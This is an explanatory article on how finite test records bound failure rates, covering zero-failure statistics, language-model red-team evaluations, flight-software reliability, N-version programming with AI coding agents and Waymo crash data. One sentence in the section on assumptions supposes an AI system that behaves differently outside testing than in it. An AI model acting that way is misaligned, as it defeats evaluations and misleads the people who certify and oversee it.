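# Certifying safety properties of AI systems from finite test runs

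## What a test record without failures shows

Certifying a safety property from tests means using a finite number of runs to put a numerical limit on how often a system fails. Surgeons, drug regulators and aircraft engineers have long had to decide how much to conclude when nothing has gone wrong yet. The problem is especially acute for AI developers because nobody can inspect a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and work out how often it will fail. Developers instead run the system many times and count the failures, and companies and regulators use the counts when they decide whether to release it.

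A trial is one test run that a scorer marks as a failure or not a failure, such as a drive along a set route or one answer to a written request (a prompt). The tester draws trials from a distribution of inputs and conditions called the test distribution. The failure rate, written p, is the probability that one trial from a stated distribution ends in failure. A clean record is a series of trials in which nobody saw a failure. The tester can't observe p directly, but can use the record to compute an upper confidence bound, which is a limit calculated by a fixed rule that has at most a stated probability, usually 5%, of giving a value below the true failure rate. A certificate is such a bound stated with its confidence level and the assumptions under which it holds.

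### Zero failures in n trials

The simplest model assumes that trials are independent and that each has the same probability p of failure. The probability of passing n trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, so 100 trials without a failure are poor evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Its chance of passing 299 in a row is slightly under 5%, and a system that fails more often has an even lower chance. A tester who sees 299 trials without a failure can therefore reject failure rates of 1% or higher at the 5% significance level.

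For any other number of trials, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound simplifies to p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is good even for short records. At 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been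 as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. A test that is large enough for a common kind of failure can therefore be nearly worthless for a rare one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask language models for harmful help. If a model refuses all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a clean record 59% of the time, and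 one with a rate of 0.01% would have one 95% of the time. A tester with 520 prompts therefore cannot reliably distinguish these two models, despite the tenfold difference in their failure rates.

### When some trials fail

Most real records contain failures. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave the general method, and it extends the reasoning for a clean record. The tester has seen k failures in n trials and asks how large p could be before a result this good, k failures or fewer, had a probability of only 5%. The probability of k or fewer failures is a sum of binomial terms, one for each possible count from 0 to k. For a single failure the equation is

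(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

where the second term covers the n different places in the series at which the one failure could have come. Setting p to 1% and solving for n gives 473. One failure therefore raises the price of the 1% bound from 299 trials to 473. If the tester stops at 299 with one failure on the record, the bound is about 1.6%.

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, not a smooth approximation to it. Its error probability never exceeds the stated 5%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulatory authorities insist on exact methods for this reason, although the methods are conservative. Failures come in whole numbers, so the error probability usually falls below 5% instead of matching it, and the bound is somewhat wider than necessary. The usual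 textbook shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations, has a worse defect. When there are no failures, the estimated standard deviation is also zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, however few tests were run. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, found intervals of this kind on standard machine-learning datasets, along with others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

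Two conventions are in use, and they give different numbers for the same record. The figures above are one-sided, which means the whole 5% error probability is assigned to the risk that the upper limit is too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes both a lower and an upper limit and assigns half of the error probability to each. With that convention, 299 trials without a failure give an upper limit of 1.23% at 95% confidence instead of 1.00%.

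The tester also has to set the number of trials beforehand. Suppose a company plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and then runs another 174 to reach the 473 that one failure requires. A system with a true failure rate of 1% can now pass either by getting through the first 299 trials without a failure or by failing once there and not at all in the extension. The combined probability is about 7.6%, so the company's confidence is a little over 92% instead of 95%.

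### The price of a more general inequality

Many proofs in machine learning instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form. For n independent trials with results of 0 or 1, the probability that the observed failure share lies below the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this limit to 5% and the observed share to zero gives an upper bound of √(ln 20 / 2n) on the true rate. To bring this bound down to 1%, a tester needs 14,979 trials without a failure, about fifty times the 299 that the exact calculation requires.

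Both answers are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials because it holds for any results within fixed limits, whatever their average, and so must allow for the largest possible variance. For pass-or-fail trials with failure rate p, the variance p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. At a failure rate of 1% the variance is about 0.01, but the inequality does not use this smaller value. The gap between the two answers widens as the target rate falls, because the Hoeffding bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the exact bound roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials. For a target of one in a million, the Hoeffding bound requires about 1.5 trillion trials without a failure, while the exact bound requires about 3 million.

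The choice of method matters much less when the observed failure rate is well above zero. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 errors in 100 trials. With a 5% chance of being wrong on each side, the exact method puts the true error rate between 30% and 47%, and Hoeffding's inequality puts it between 26% and 50%. Hoeffding's inequality is useful when trials yield partial scores, because the binomial formula applies only to pass-or-fail results. For a pass-or-fail record, the only reason to use the inequality is convenience in a proof.

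### Failing a system that is good enough

The 5% limits the chance of passing a system whose failure rate is 1% or more. It doesn't limit the chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% threshold, has a 0.995^299, or about 22%, chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, so it would be rejected nearly four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate of about one in 5,800, which is about 58 times lower than the threshold.

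A tester can instead allow a few failures and run more trials. Under every plan in the following table, a system with a 1% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a 0.5% system passes | Chance that a 0.1% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The extra 174 trials of the second plan are well worth running for a developer who believes the system is ten times better than it has to be. But if the system is only twice as good as required, even the plan with 773 trials gives it less than a 50% chance of passing. Showing that one system is better than another takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that a laboratory would need about 3,679 prompts for each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

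The 5% is only a convention, and Kaur derives a replacement from how bad each kind of mistake would be. The calculation compares a failure rate of p with a rate of half that. A record of n trials without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. At 520 trials, with p at 0.1%, that factor is 0.77, which would hardly change anyone's mind. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who regards releasing an unsafe system as a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, should want a factor of at most 1/100. This takes 915 trials without a failure when p is 1% and 9,204 when p is 0.1%. These figures depend on the choice to compare p with half of p, and somebody has to defend that choice as well as the hundred-to-one ratio.

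### The meaning of 95% confidence

The 95% describes the rule that produces the bound. Clopper and Pearson defined it as the percentage of repeated samples in which the rule's prediction is correct. If a laboratory tested a thousand systems and computed a bound for each, it should expect at most about 50 of them to fall below the true rate. Any single computed bound is either above or below the true rate. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory, asked whether the probability applies to such a single case and answered "obviously in the negative".

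*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes that reply and uses a deliberately silly rule to show why Neyman was right. A researcher measures some quantity twice. If the first measurement is larger, the researcher announces that the true average could be any number; otherwise, the researcher announces an empty range. The rule is correct half the time, so it is a 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who sees the announcement knows whether it is true. The zero-failure bound is a far more sensible rule, but its 95% also describes how often the rule is right over repeated use, not the probability that a particular bound is right.

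The difference matters in practice when bad systems are common. Suppose 1,000 systems take a 299-trial test. Of these, 950 have a failure rate just over 1%, and 50 have a rate of 0.1%. About 47 of the bad systems pass, which is the 5% that the test allows. About 37 of the good ones pass, so more than half of the systems with a clean record are bad. If the proportions were reversed, fewer than one in 200 of the systems that pass would be bad, even though the test and the confidence level are the same.

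Calculating the probability that this particular system is safe therefore also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each failure rate was before the tests. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test record. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a case from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, gives almost the same limit, 3/(n + 1). But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior built around that rate gives a 95% limit of 0.11%. Other priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give limits from 1.8% down to nearly zero. When the record contains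 no failures, the data do little to correct the prior, so the choice of prior can determine the answer. This choice is disputed in practice for driverless cars.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject because a newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that upper bound as the actual rate is cautious about the test, but it makes the disease look less likely. It gives the baby a chance of just under 2% of having the disease, compared with 5.3% using the average rate from a prior based on medical advice.

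### Four assumptions behind the bound

All these calculations assume that the system stays fixed, that the trials are drawn independently from the distribution that matters, and that the scoring is correct. A record without failures is no evidence for any of these assumptions. Langford, who considers a fixed classifier with known correct answers, calls independent draws from the right distribution "the only unverifiable assumption". For AI systems in use, the assumptions that the system stays fixed and that the scoring is correct also need to be justified.

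A developer who retrains a model, or repairs a fault that the tests exposed, has a new system. Tests of the old system count as evidence about the new one only to the extent that someone can argue the change made no difference. Under Langford's version of the requirement, the developer must also commit to the system before learning anything about the test examples. Picking the best of many tested candidates violates that condition even if no candidate changes.

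The statistical bound from a clean test record applies to real use only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as real inputs. Suppose a fault appears only with one kind of input, which makes up a millionth of the test distribution and half of real use. Almost every 299-trial test would be clean, but the system would fail in about half of real uses. Existing test sets can also differ from real use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and under 0.06 against the real messages, which shows that the two sets do not represent ordinary traffic. Their designers wanted them to resemble the requests of actual attackers, but whether they do is unknown because there is no large public collection of real attacks.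 A system that behaves differently outside testing also breaks the assumption that tests match use, because its trials then come from conditions that do not occur in use.

Dependence between trials is easier to overlook because the number of runs does not show it. If a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each and the model's response to a given prompt hardly varies, the 300 runs provide only 30 trials' worth of evidence about the range of prompts, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. When runs of the same prompt are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of runs by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 runs to the equivalent of about 158 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 55. Kaur treats such figures as a rough guide and recommends modeling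 the dependence itself for the final bound.

Published results often leave unclear what should count as a trial. By Kaur's account, Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave four bad cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Counting prompts gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of bad responses is what matters to users, but it can't be calculated because the report did not say how many of the 1,640 were bad. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluation protocol, handles a similar choice more carefully. Its method raised no false alarms on 20 components in a control condition, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting components separately under each operating regime gave 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its verdict on the 20 components, which was enough to meet a tolerance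 of 20% fixed in advance, and treats the lower figure as descriptive only.

Scoring errors can make a system look safer or less safe than it is. If the scorer catches only half of all failures, a system with a failure rate of 2% shows failures at a rate of 1%, so 299 clean trials support a bound of 2% rather than 1%. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, tells readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse events when a report lists none. A scorer that wrongly flags one harmless result in 300 would fail a flawless system in 63% of 299-trial tests. With language models, the scorer is often another model, and there may be no agreed line between a harmful answer and a merely dubious one. Nazeri and colleagues allow the scorer to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. These would classify some answers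 differently, so the same set of answers could yield three failure rates, each with its own valid bound.

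## Why testing cannot demonstrate the failure rates set for flight software

Aviation regulators set failure rates so low that no manufacturer can confirm them by testing before an aircraft enters service. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ranks failures by the harm they would do. A catastrophic failure would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour.

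According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from a requirement that all the systems of an aircraft together should cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition must occur less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

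### A billion hours of testing

If one hour of operation counts as one trial, the zero-failure bound applies directly. By the rule of three, showing with the usual 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on a single unit.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the test, but not by enough to demonstrate these failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. Running the tests faster than real time helps most with slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and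 each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a single copy would need only 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so at the same testing speed it would need over a million years.

Computers have since become much cheaper. A thousand emulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would simulate a billion hours in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the automatic scoring can be trusted.

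### An even chance of surviving as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after watching a program run without failure. Suppose the program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of surviving t hours is then e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing about the program treats every value of λ from zero upwards as equally plausible. After t₀ failure-free hours, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a distribution with density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates more strongly as t₀ grows. Averaging the chance of survival over that distribution gives

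P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion hours. For the program to have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer must already have seen it run for a billion hours without failing.

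Littlewood and Strigini themselves call this prior "rather unrealistic". It spreads belief evenly over an infinite range, which puts almost all of it on very high failure rates, so the observer is pessimistic as well as ignorant. But the result agrees with the classical calculation, because the observer's 95% limit on λ is again 3/t₀, the rule of three. Another common prior for expressing ignorance, with weights proportional to 1/λ, gives no usable forecast when the record has no failures.

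An observer who knows the software well can start from a more favourable prior, and the paper calculates how favourable it must be. In its example, the program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. One prior that meets this requirement after the test already gives the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins. The test raises that chance to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from whatever justified the prior. Later work on conservative Bayesian inference requires the observer to specify only part of a prior, but that part also needs a justification.

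### Reliability growth models

Test hours might support a stronger claim if the record showed the software improving. During development, engineers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and start again, and the times between failures tend to lengthen. A reliability growth model fits a smooth curve to those times to estimate the present failure rate or predict the rate after further repairs. This often works for modest reliability targets, provided the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use.

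Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, however. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures was 289 units of running time, and the testing up to then had taken 22 times as long. After 130 failures the estimate was 1,054 units, and the testing had taken 70 times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while the rest take longer to find and repairing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and most reliability growth models leave out this possibility or average it out.

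Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experimental programs to estimate how long repeated testing and repair would take to reach the aviation target. In one of the six programs, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.077% over six successive versions. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the target for a ten-hour mission is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing on average. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

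Even these figures assume that the curve is right. A power law, in which the failure probability falls as a fixed power of the number of faults removed, fits the same six points slightly better:

| Curve fitted to the six versions | Strength of correlation | Predicted failure probability at fault 7 | At fault 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant division per repair | 0.91 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
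| Power law | 0.97 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two curves differ by a factor of about four at the next fault and more than 500 million at the 24th. Under the power law, the program would need about 2,600 repairs to reach the target, rather than 23.

Researchers have published many growth models, and none gives accurate results for every program. In 1986 Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood proposed choosing among them by how well each had predicted earlier failures of the program in question. Each model uses the failures so far to forecast the time to the next one. When that failure occurs, the analyst scores the forecast, adds the new time to the record and repeats the process. A good model's forecasts are right about as often as their stated probabilities imply, and they assign a higher probability to what happened than other models' forecasts do. Littlewood and Strigini thought this method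 had largely solved the problem of choosing a model for ordinary reliability levels.

A model's record of accurate forecasts does not justify a forecast far beyond the data, because those forecasts were checked only against failures frequent enough to appear in the test. Good forecasts at one failure per thousand inputs give little information about whether the curve keeps its shape down to one in a hundred trillion. Butler and Finelli add that a model that is less accurate at moderate failure rates could be more accurate at very low ones. Finding out would take the impossibly long test that the model was supposed to replace. Forecasts of rare language-model failures from small samples of prompts also depend on a curve continuing beyond the data.

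Reliability growth models can still help with more limited decisions. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) combines their predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing the Space Shuttle's flight software. The paper presents the predictions as a way to increase trust in the software, a much weaker claim than a demonstrated rate of one failure in a billion hours.

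### Several programs and a vote

Engineers achieve very low failure rates in hardware by using several components in parallel. Three computers with separate power supplies and a majority vote give a wrong result only if at least two fail together. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer.

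Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows why voting among three programs is appealing. If each program fails on a given input with probability p, and the failures are independent, the majority vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or roughly 3p². With p at one in a million and one input a second, the system has about a one-in-90-million chance of failing in a given hour. A tester can check each program's rate with about 3 million clean trials, so a practical test seems to support a very low system failure rate. Without independence, however, their calculation allows any system failure rate from zero to about 1% per hour.

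*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs, and a program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

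Individually, the programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

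Programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 1% of those and on no others. Each program then has a failure rate of one in 10,000. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in 100 million inputs, but the pair actually fails together once in a million.

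Knight and Leveson acknowledged their experiment's limits. It covered one problem, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. About half of the faults in their experiment involved two or more programs, but another experiment found far less overlap. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 programs, with some positive correlation in under 12% of them. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The size of the effect therefore varies between projects, so a manufacturer cannot apply a correction factor from one project to another.

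*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs, written by various models in three programming languages, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

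Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful in engineering, which it is for a developer who just wants fewer failures. But if the programs had kept their individual failure rates and failed independently, the average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times, so a certificate that assumed independence would have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than 400.

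Even a more successful experiment could not establish independence at the level aviation needs. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with pairs failing together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an analyst who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion hours, over 300 times too low. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would again take about as many hours as testing the whole system.

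### What design, proof and process can add

Under its guidance, the FAA uses the numerical targets as aids to engineering judgement and does not require a billion-hour test. It also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance, which means checking that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected to the equivalent approach in the aviation software standards of the time. They argued that the standards required a very low failure probability but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

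They objected that nobody knows how to convert good practice into a number of failures per hour. Suppose a company has used the same development method on n earlier projects, and all of them met the target. An observer who began with no opinion of the method should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next system falls short is 1 in 12. This calculation favors the company, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed the ten successes.

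Mathematical proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think to try. It also avoids the problem that software is not continuous. An engineer who has tested a beam under a heavy load can infer that it will hold a lighter one, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a nearly identical one. However, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and either the description or the proof may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that although the tools had improved, nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

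They also proposed a better way to express what proof and careful development contribute. These methods aim to remove all faults, so they are evidence about the probability that a program has none, which Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection. If an observer is 99% sure that a program is perfect, the failure rate they should expect is one hundredth of the rate it would have if it were imperfect. To claim one failure in a billion hours, the observer would still have to justify both the 99% and the belief that an imperfect version would fail less than once in 10 million hours.

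Designers can also make a system depend less on its software. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends keeping the number of interacting components small enough for proof and reliability analysis to be practical. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and to rely on separate protection where they needed greater reliability. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. By 2011, however, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands.

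Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers who simply follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. Littlewood and Strigini likewise reject any fixed limit on what a developer can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Combining that evidence is the hardest part. A manufacturer may have a long clean record, a proof of some properties and an experienced team, but the same mistake can affect all three, such as a misunderstanding of what the aircraft will encounter, and nobody has a reliable way to quantify that overlap. In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with machine-learning components, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) ask developers to list the reasons each claim might be wrong and to answer them. They describe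 calculating overall confidence as a research topic, and in many situations they expect assessors to judge for themselves whether the remaining doubts are significant.

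## What millions of driverless miles establish

Driverless cars have a less demanding standard to meet than flight software. Road crashes in the United States kill about one person for every 90 million miles driven, and a large fleet can cover that distance in a few months. Road tests can therefore come much closer than flight software tests to showing whether a system meets its standard, although deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure.

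### The forecast of 2016

In 2016 the research institute RAND published a calculation of how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and treated each mile as a trial. The zero-failure bound then gives the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

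n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the cars, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Showing that driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a 20% improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles to show. Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic because the calculations assumed a known, fixed human death rate, when the rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million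 miles in 1994. They concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone.

Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, objected on a mailing list that the 100-car fleet in Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation is absurdly small. That fleet would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles they require for estimating the death rate to within 20%. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would need 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND calculation concerns the decision to allow cars onto the roads in large numbers. A regulator can see from past records that most airliners have been safe, but has to judge a new type before it has a record. A fleet of 100,000 cars would provide evidence only after large-scale use had been approved, while other road users bore the risk.

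### The record through June 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the largest open record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo puts the reduction at 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

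Three is a small number, and Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval to allow for that. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events when the average count is μ. The upper limit is the value of μ at which three crashes or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, and so μ ≈ 8.8

The lower limit, found in the same way, is about 0.6. Dividing both limits by the mileage gives a range from 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The top of this range is less than a sixth of the human rate.

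Waymo uses a binomial calculation for the percentage difference between its crash rate and the human rate. The calculation pools Waymo's crashes with the human drivers' crashes. If the two rates were equal, the probability that a pooled crash was Waymo's would equal Waymo's share of the total miles. The exact Clopper-Pearson method sets limits on Waymo's true share of the crashes, which convert to limits on the ratio of the two rates. Earlier in the record, for example, Waymo had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, where the human rate implied 117. The estimated reduction is 71%, with an interval from about 59% to 80%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so once the human record exceeds 100 million miles, adding more of it hardly changes the interval.

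The confidence interval for a comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends on how many crashes Waymo's fleet has had, or would be expected to have had at the human rate, and on how large the difference is. Comparisons of frequent outcomes therefore become conclusive before comparisons of rare ones. Critics often point out that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, but this has little effect on the interval.

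### Two fatal crashes

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small to show a significant difference. Other sources allow a rough calculation. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found no fatal crash of a driverless Waymo through 2024. On January 19, 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car entered a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) mentions no other death in its review of the company's serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026.

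Waymo's vehicles have been in at least two fatal crashes in roughly 220 million miles. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving on surface streets in four of Waymo's areas, a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about double the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, which is also how the comparison counts Waymo's crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 4.9 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

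| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 79% to 85% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 77% to 85% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% lower |
| Death, through March 2026 | 4.9 | 2 | 95% lower to 49% higher |

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had two or fewer fatal crashes about 14% of the time. The count is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes. A fleet with the national rate of 1.09 would have done this well 57% of the time, so the count is no evidence that Waymo's cars beat that rate. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles of the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. Establishing the same bound with two deaths takes 578 million miles.

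Deaths may not have fallen by the same 95% as serious crashes overall. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so the two fatal crashes are probably two of its three serious crashes, whereas only about one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal. In both fatal crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and better driving software may do little to prevent such collisions.

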